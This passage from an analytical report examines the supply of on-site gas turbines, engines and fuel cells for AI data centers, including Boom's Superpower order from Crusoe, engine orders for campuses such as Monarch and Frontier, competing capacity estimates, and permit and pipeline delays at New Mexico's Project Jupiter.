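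Thomas also cites an estimate that about 1,000 aircraft engines will retire over the next decade. Far more engines will retire worldwide, so the figure probably refers to one model. If that model is the CF6-80C2 and ProEnergy could convert all 1,000, they would provide 48 GW of capacity, or about 5 GW added each year. In practice, ProEnergy would get only some of them, because retired engines still have value to airlines.

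Airlines' demand for parts is clearest with the CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Pope writes that AerFin, a British parts dealer, bought three to take apart and found enough good hardware to return one to service. FTAI Aviation, a New York company that repairs and leases jet engines, now wants CFM56s for generators. Its chief executive, Joe Adams, said engines headed for disassembly are "worth more to us" than their parts would fetch.

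FTAI has contracts for more than 100 generators in 2027 and 2028. Each supplies 23 MW continuously, so the contracts total at least 2.3 GW, more than ProEnergy's known data center sales. An unnamed cloud company placed a $1.465 billion order in July 2026. Under an agreement with United Airlines, FTAI supplies a working CFM56 before a scheduled engine removal and then buys the removed engine, so the airline isn't left short of engines.

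Used power turbines are another source, and they don't need converting. Bot Mutiny gives the prices that Reuters collected for its report of November 9, 2026:

| Turbine | Price per kW |
|---|---|
| Refurbished | about $1,300 |
| Used, in good condition | $1,500–1,700 |
| New | $2,000–2,500 |

These figures come from a broker and a consultancy, and actual sale prices can differ considerably. Reuters cites two used 14.5 MW Solar Turbines machines that sold for $12.5 million, compared with about $35 million new. If those prices are for the pair, they equal only $430 and $1,200 per kilowatt. If they are for each turbine, the new price is about $2,400 per kilowatt, which fits the table, but the used price is still only $860.

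A buyer with enough money can also acquire a whole fleet of existing turbines. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*, reports that Musk bought APR Energy, whose trailer-mounted turbines can generate more than 1 GW. At the estimated price of $1 billion, he paid no more than about $1,000 per kilowatt. The purchase helps xAI, but it moves capacity from one user to another and doesn't add to the total supply.

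### Crusoe's order from Boom

Before it turned to Boom, Crusoe bought conventional aeroderivatives. It ordered ten LM2500XPRESS turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, totaling nearly 1 GW. By January 2026 it had completed ten turbines at Abilene with 360 MW of combined capacity. These were probably not all GE machines, because their average of 36 MW falls between the roughly 34 MW of an LM2500XPRESS and the 38 MW of the Titan 350, an industrial turbine that Crusoe also uses there.

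Crusoe still wanted more. Its co-founder Cully Cavness told Scholl that the company had "bought all the turbines we can get" and had chips with nothing to plug them into. Scholl had also heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a lack of power was holding OpenAI back. About three months later, Crusoe and Boom had a contract.

That December, Boom Supersonic (2025) announced that Crusoe had ordered 29 Superpower turbines of 42 MW each, or 1.21 GW in total. (Crusoe also bought 29 turbines from GE Vernova in a separate order.) Boom put its order backlog at more than $1.25 billion, or about $43 million per turbine and $1,030 per kilowatt.

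That is about half the price Reuters gives for a new turbine, but the two prices may not cover the same things. Boom's price presumably includes the generator, since Boom is buying the generators itself. It probably leaves out installation, the gas connection, transformers and spare units. If the finished plant costs $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the range for an installed aeroderivative turbine, Crusoe will spend $2.1–2.4 billion in total.

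Buyers will probably also need to add pollution controls. Boom lists four trailers per turbine, for the air intake, turbine, generator and exhaust, and its specifications include neither a catalyst nor a NOx figure. Boom advertises that the machine needs no water, which rules out water injection and leaves either a low-emission combustor or an exhaust catalyst. If 29 turbines ran all year at one site, they would need to emit less than about 0.02 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour to stay below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The permit for xAI's permanent plant in Southaven allows a higher rate.

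Crusoe would not save on fuel either. Boom Supersonic's *Superpower* gives the turbine's efficiency as 39%, or a heat rate of about 8,750 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is typical for an aeroderivative turbine.

### Full power at 110°F

Boom's main technical claim is that Superpower still produces 42 MW at 110°F, while older turbines lose 20 to 30% of their output. Heat does reduce output because of how gas turbines work.

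A gas turbine takes in roughly the same volume of air at any temperature, but that air has about 9% less mass at 110°F than at 59°F, the standard temperature for ratings. Each pound of hot air also takes about 10% more work to compress. The compressor therefore uses about as much power as it does at 59°F, while less gas passes through the turbine section.

Suppose that on a 59°F day the turbine section produces 100 MW and the compressor uses 50 MW, leaving 50 MW for the generator. At 110°F, 9% less air flows through the engine. If the gas enters the turbine at the same temperature as before, the turbine section produces 91 MW and the compressor still uses 50 MW, so the generator gets 41 MW, or 18% less. The operator can't make up the loss by burning more fuel, because the turbine blades would overheat. Real losses can be larger, since the compressor also works less well in hot air.

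Scholl argues that a supersonic engine avoids the problem because it has to run hot all the time. At Mach 1.7 and 60,000 feet, the air outside is about −70°F, but slowing it in the engine's intake heats it to around 160°F. An engine that can run for hours on air that hot should cope with a Texas summer.

To hold 42 MW at 110°F, Boom's Superpower turbine must have spare capacity on a cool day, so Boom is in effect selling a larger engine with a lower rating. That can still be a good deal, because a conventional turbine that loses 30% of its output in the heat would need a 60 MW rating to produce 42 MW at that temperature. But many operators already recover much of the loss by cooling the incoming air, as ProEnergy's package does. Superpower's advantage over those plants is mostly that it saves the water or electricity used for cooling. Its hot-weather output is still a design target, because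 Boom has not yet tested a complete turbine.

### What Boom has built so far

When it announced the Crusoe order, Boom planned to make more than 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030, or about 95 machines. In October 2026, it unveiled a factory in the Denver area meant to produce 2 GW a year, or almost one turbine a week (Boom Supersonic, 2026). By then, Boom had completed one core.

Boom first fired that core on November 21, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, reports that the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine had never run together. About 2,000 sensors recorded temperatures, pressures and vibration. The run was short and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). Scholl said his team had put the chance of a successful start below 50%, and the start took two attempts.

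The core test was a real achievement for a company that had never built an engine, but it did not include the extra compressor stages, the power turbine or the generator, and a short run can't show how parts wear. Boom plans to begin deliveries in mid-2027. InternetUA reports that Boom also hopes to test a full engine then, which would leave almost no time to fix any problems the test reveals.

Crusoe may not receive its last turbines until 2028, even if Boom keeps to its plan, because generator deliveries run from mid-2026 through 2028. Baker Hughes (2026) announced a contract for 25 generators with a headline figure of 1.21 GW, although 25 machines of 42 MW make only 1.05 GW. Boom had ordered six others in 2025, bringing the total to 31, enough for Crusoe's 29 turbines and two more.

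### Is it a sensible bet?

Boom appeals to Crusoe because Crusoe would be among its first turbine customers, whereas established makers had sold out years ahead. Those makers also share a few suppliers of turbine blades. Boom is building its own foundry and says it will make 85% of each turbine in-house. That figure is by weight, so it doesn't show whether Boom can make the blades, which are light but among the hardest parts to make. If the foundry can cast blades in quantity, Boom will add to the world's supply of turbines. Otherwise, it will have to wait for blades from the same suppliers as other makers.

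Boom gains revenue and experience from selling turbines for use on the ground. These turbines don't need an aviation certificate, so Boom can sell them before regulators approve the engine for passenger flights. Scholl wants the core to run for "hundreds of thousands of hours" in data centers before it carries passengers. Crusoe's 29 turbines would together reach about 250,000 hours in a year of continuous operation.

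Boom would learn how its engine ages by running it at Crusoe's data centers, which helps Boom but is a risk for Crusoe. Boom had never sold a power product before this order. Rolls-Royce left Boom's engine project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, so Boom decided to develop the engine itself. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) relays growing doubts about Boom's plan to launch its airliner by 2029, including some from the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers.

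A late delivery would be expensive, but a design flaw that appears after several thousand hours of operation would be worse, because all 29 turbines and any spares of the same model would have it. Crusoe's turbines from GE Vernova, Solar and ProEnergy would not share that flaw, so Crusoe would take less risk by spreading Boom's Superpower turbines among them than by building a data center that runs on Superpower alone.

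## Engine orders, and how much power these machines can supply

Crusoe got around the turbine shortage by ordering turbines from a company that had never sold one. Other developers have turned to piston engines, which several manufacturers already build in large numbers. The biggest engine orders are for gigawatts of capacity, but most of the campuses that will use them are still under construction.

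### Caterpillar, Wärtsilä and INNIO

In January 2026, the developer American Intelligence & Power Corporation ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar G3516 engines for the Monarch Compute Campus, an off-grid site in Mason County, West Virginia. Two months later, the developer announced its own sale to the cloud company Nscale (Marcellus Drilling News, *Mason County, WV Data Center*, 2026). The state's preliminary air review covers 864 gas engines, or about 2.3 MW each (Meadows, *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, 2026). Caterpillar is scheduled to deliver the engines from September 2026 to August 2027, an average of 72 a month.

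The site wasn't ready for the first of them. In *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026), Nscale's site manager said in September that crews were still doing groundwork and had not started on the buildings. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as the start of operation.

Microsoft signed with Nscale for 1.35 GW, and Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a reported $45 billion deal for Nscale to supply Anthropic with 460 MW for six years. The Anthropic deal works out to about $16 million per MW a year, well above the $10–12 million that Cleanview uses. If the two deals don't overlap and both figures are computing load, the tenants need 1.81 GW for their chips alone. The 2 GW of engines would then leave too little for cooling and spares, and Nscale would have to buy more.

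Formaldehyde from Monarch's engines is also a problem, though it gets less attention than NOx. The state's review estimates the engines' potential formaldehyde emissions at about 299 tons a year, compared with a major-source threshold of 10 tons. Per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly four times the rate the NAACP alleges for xAI's turbines in Southaven, if the NAACP's 19-ton figure covers the first 27 turbines. Meadows, who supports the project, objects that these are potential emissions from a plant that has not yet run. The review found that the plant can meet air-quality requirements.

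Caterpillar's other big order is twice the size and less certain. Joule Capital Partners chose the G3520K, an engine of roughly 2 MW, for an off-grid campus in Millard County, Utah. Power Magazine's *Engine Power Plants Surge as Data Centers Drive Unprecedented Demand* describes the deal as 4 GW of "total energy capacity" and mentions backup generators and equipment that uses waste heat for cooling, so the main engines may supply less than 4 GW. Joule planned to receive its first engines in March 2026 and have 455 MW available by the end of the year. As of mid-2026, the campus had no tenant, and its first building shells would not be ready until 2027.

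Wärtsilä, a Finnish company known for ship engines, sells much larger machines. One US data center order is for 24 of its 50SG engines, which together supply 429 MW, or about 18 MW each. An investor-owned utility will own and operate that plant, so it may well be on the utility's side of the meter, in which case it shouldn't be counted as behind-the-meter power.

The large engine project closest to operation is probably OpenAI's Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas. VoltaGrid, which owns generators and sells their output under long-term contracts, is installing 620 of INNIO's Jenbacher engines there. Thomas puts their total capacity at 2.58 GW, divided into ten blocks. In spring 2026, satellite images showed five buildings under construction but no generators. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that OpenAI would start operations "imminently," while Thomas had expected most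 of the power to come in 2027. Both could be right, since VoltaGrid can start one block at a time.

### Why orders moved to engines

In October 2025, buyers of aeroderivative turbines faced lead times of 12 to 18 months, according to Good (2025). By September 2026, turbines were sold out through 2030.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute the shift to engines to weaker competition from other buyers. Utilities also buy turbines, so data center developers have to compete with them for every factory slot. Utilities buy far fewer engines, so engine makers can sell more of any extra output to data centers. New suppliers have also entered the market. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts in 2025, and 22 a year later.

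Engines also handle a varying load better than turbines do. The low-NOx combustors in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full power. When demand falls, an operator with several hundred engines can shut some down and run the rest near full power.

This flexibility requires more labor. A plant with hundreds of generators needs a lot of wiring, and electricians are already the largest trade on data center sites, so the plant and the data center compete for the same workers.

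### From 90 GW of plans to 2 GW of power

Estimates of the total power from these machines range from 2 GW to 90 GW, mostly because they count projects at different stages.

| Estimate | GW | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026: all plans | about 90 | nameplate capacity at 59 US sites |
| of which announced only | 53.3 | 33 sites |
| of which permitted | 32.5 | 16 sites |
| of which under construction | 1.1 | 6 sites |
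| of which operating | 2.0 | 4 sites |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026: firm orders | 75 | equipment for behind-the-meter AI computing |
| Holbrook and colleagues: running by the end of 2026 | about 3 | US computing load |

xAI had about 1.5 GW of the 2 GW that Thomas found operating. Crusoe's turbines at Abilene supplied 360 MW, and a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, had the remaining 132 MW.

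Developers risk little by announcing a project, and can risk only slightly more by getting a permit. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer of a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas paid a $900 fee and received authorization in 26 days. An application can also cover far more capacity than the developer is ready to build. The pending air permit for the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas is for 5,230 MW, about seven times what the contracted gas could run.

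Cleanview also seems to use "permitted" loosely. Thomas lists 3.85 GW of permitted Bloom Energy fuel cells, a total that is hard to reach without the 2.45 GW planned for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which had no air permit. Only 1.1 GW of generating plant was under construction in mid-2026, but Thomas elsewhere lists 7.8 GW as "under construction" because he counts sites where work on the data center itself has begun.

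### What a firm order is worth

SemiAnalysis counts binding orders that manufacturers have received, and Holbrook and colleagues dismiss many other trackers' totals as "speculative, baseless announcements." SemiAnalysis's 75 GW of orders is still about twice the capacity that Cleanview lists as permitted, under construction or operating. Part of the gap is due to timing, because buyers placed about 20 GW of the orders in the second quarter of 2026, just as Cleanview was finishing its survey. SemiAnalysis may also include projects abroad, since it limits its year-end figure to the United States but doesn't say whether its order total is limited that way. The rest is probably equipment that buyers ordered before getting a permit.

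A binding order doesn't guarantee power on schedule. Holbrook and colleagues report that some buyers have paid deposits on turbines, mostly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a site for them. SemiAnalysis ties each order to a project, which should exclude most of these speculative orders, but some projects fail, and owners are already reselling the turbines. Those turbines will still generate power somewhere, but later than planned, and a tracker that doesn't record a resale could count the same turbine twice.

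Both companies sell data on this market and gain customers from a bigger boom, which is a reason to be careful with both totals. Outsiders can check Cleanview's 90 GW against its downloadable list of 59 projects and their capacities, but SemiAnalysis keeps the project-level data behind its 75 GW for paying clients. The sales motive is less of a reason to doubt Thomas's count of what is running, because a figure of about 2% does little to make the market look large.

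### Two different 3 GW figures

Cleanview expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generators to be operating by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW, but its figure isn't directly comparable because it counts the computing that the generators support.

An off-grid site needs much more generating capacity than its computing load, because it must also power cooling and keep spare generators. Frontier has 1.4 GW of computing and between 2.1 and 2.6 GW of engines, depending on which count of the engines is right. Jupiter plans 1.3 GW of computing and 2.45 GW of fuel cells. At those ratios, 3 GW of computing would need about 4.5 to 5.7 GW of generators, well above Cleanview's forecast.

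Some of the difference may come from xAI, which has run its sites with few spares and some grid power. SemiAnalysis also expected Frontier to start sooner, but its report is inconsistent about whether the 3 GW is already running or will be running by the end of the year.

At the same ratios, the 75 GW of orders would support roughly 40 to 50 GW of computing if every machine were delivered and installed.

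### Taking out fuel cells and frame turbines

Both totals also include equipment other than small turbines and piston engines, such as frame turbines at some sites and Bloom's fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction without burning it.

Thomas traced about 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment to its manufacturers, including 3.9 GW of fuel cells. He found only one site with frame turbines, presumably Homer City in Pennsylvania, where the developer plans 4.5 GW. Holbrook and colleagues add a second, a Google campus in Wyoming with more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines. Subtracting the fuel cells and both frame-turbine sites leaves about 17 or 18 GW for small turbines and engines, or around 14 GW without Joule's 4 GW.

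The 75 GW is harder to break down. Fuel cells make up about 3.8 GW of it, and an unknown share of the remaining 71 GW is frame turbines.

In October 2025, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated a potential market of 8 to 10 GW through 2030 for small turbines alone, Good reports. Buyers reached that range in less than a year. Excluding Homer City, Thomas's mid-2026 figures include about 4.1 GW of turbines from GE Vernova, 2.7 GW from Solar Turbines and 1.05 GW from ProEnergy, or nearly 8 GW in total. The orders placed with Boom and FTAI would bring the total to more than 11 GW.

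### Can the factories keep up?

Engine makers are expanding quickly. Caterpillar plans to nearly triple its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO made 3.5 GW of engines in 2025, most of which Frontier alone would have taken, and expects to make around 10 GW a year by 2030. Wärtsilä is expanding more cautiously, spending €140 million to raise capacity by 35%, and its new lines won't open until early 2028.

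In February 2026, Jefferies expected manufacturers of behind-the-meter equipment to produce about 46 GW a year worldwide by 2030, up from about 21 GW in 2025. Latitude Media reports that these suppliers had sold about 65% of their 2028 output and 33% of their 2029 output, and that Jefferies no longer saw generating equipment as the main bottleneck.

That conclusion may already be out of date. The 20 GW of orders that SemiAnalysis reports for the second quarter of 2026 nearly equals everything those manufacturers made in 2025. If output grows by 17% a year, as Jefferies expects, 75 GW is about two and a half years of production from September 2026. The same factories also supply hospitals, utilities and ships. Some of the orders are for frame turbines from other factories, so the wait is probably shorter. Still, "33% booked" may not mean quick delivery in 2029.

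Jefferies's claims about the other bottlenecks are better supported. It expects shortages of transformers, switchgear and skilled labor, and Holbrook and colleagues agree. A finished engine can't supply power until electricians connect it. It also needs a permit and a gas supply, as Oracle and OpenAI have found in New Mexico.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where Oracle is to supply OpenAI with 1.3 GW of computing. In November 2025, its developers applied for air permits for two gas plants, East and West. The West plant was to have 54 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.7 GW, including 34 TM2500s, the model xAI used in Southaven.

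The developers tried to keep each plant just below the 250-ton threshold for NOx. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons a year, but they offered to limit its operation so that it would emit no more than 248.9. State regulators decided they could not practically enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, and the state ruled the applications complete. The state then received more than 7,000 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing.

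In April 2026, the developers withdrew both applications and switched to Bloom fuel cells. The new design would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, roughly 92% less than the turbines. Nebius made a similar change in New Jersey, where it had struggled to get a permit for 400 MW of piston engines. In both cases, the makers of small turbines and engines lost a customer because of the permit dispute.

The redesign made the permit easier to defend but did not secure it. The state's Supreme Court halted the process in August. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the justices unanimously let it resume in September and rejected an environmental group's challenge. The state then had until November 23 to decide. *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) called the timeline "unrealistic"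 and reported that neither the environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on it officially. On November 5, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing. This was the developers' first request for a delay, and the finished buildings still had no power.

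Even with a permit, the fuel cells would have no fuel. Like turbines, they need natural gas, and the pipeline meant to supply it, Green Chile, missed its contractual start date of August 15. The pipeline company, Transwestern, moved the date to February 1, 2027, but to meet it would have needed federal approval by about November, faster than any comparable project on record. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

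In July, New Mexico's land commissioner refused for a second time to let the Project Jupiter pipeline cross state trust land, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). In October, the state's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*).

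At Cleanview's rental rate, 1.3 GW of computing earns more than $1 billion a month. Oracle could not have avoided this delay by paying more for generators. Building in Texas might have avoided it, because a developer there can build a pipeline within the state without waiting for federal approval of the route.

### How much could run by the end of 2027?

Thomas gives a range of 5 to 13 GW for all behind-the-meter power by the end of 2027. The top of the range assumes that every project with a tenant stays on schedule, but several have already fallen behind.

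It also includes about 3.7 GW of fuel cells, at Jupiter, in Wyoming and probably at the Nebius site. That leaves a little over 9 GW of small turbines and engines. Monarch accounts for 2 GW of this, and if it starts at the end of 2027, most of its engines won't run until 2028. Without Monarch, the upper figure falls to about 7 GW. The low figure of 5 GW changes less because it is already based on long delays at projects like Jupiter.

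A reasonable range for small turbines and engines is about 5 to 7 GW, roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times what was running in mid-2026. Where the total falls in that range depends most on Frontier, whose 2.58 GW is more than the whole industry had in operation when Thomas counted. xAI will probably add little, because its permanent 1.2 GW plant in Southaven has about the same capacity as the temporary turbines it has agreed to remove by July 2027.
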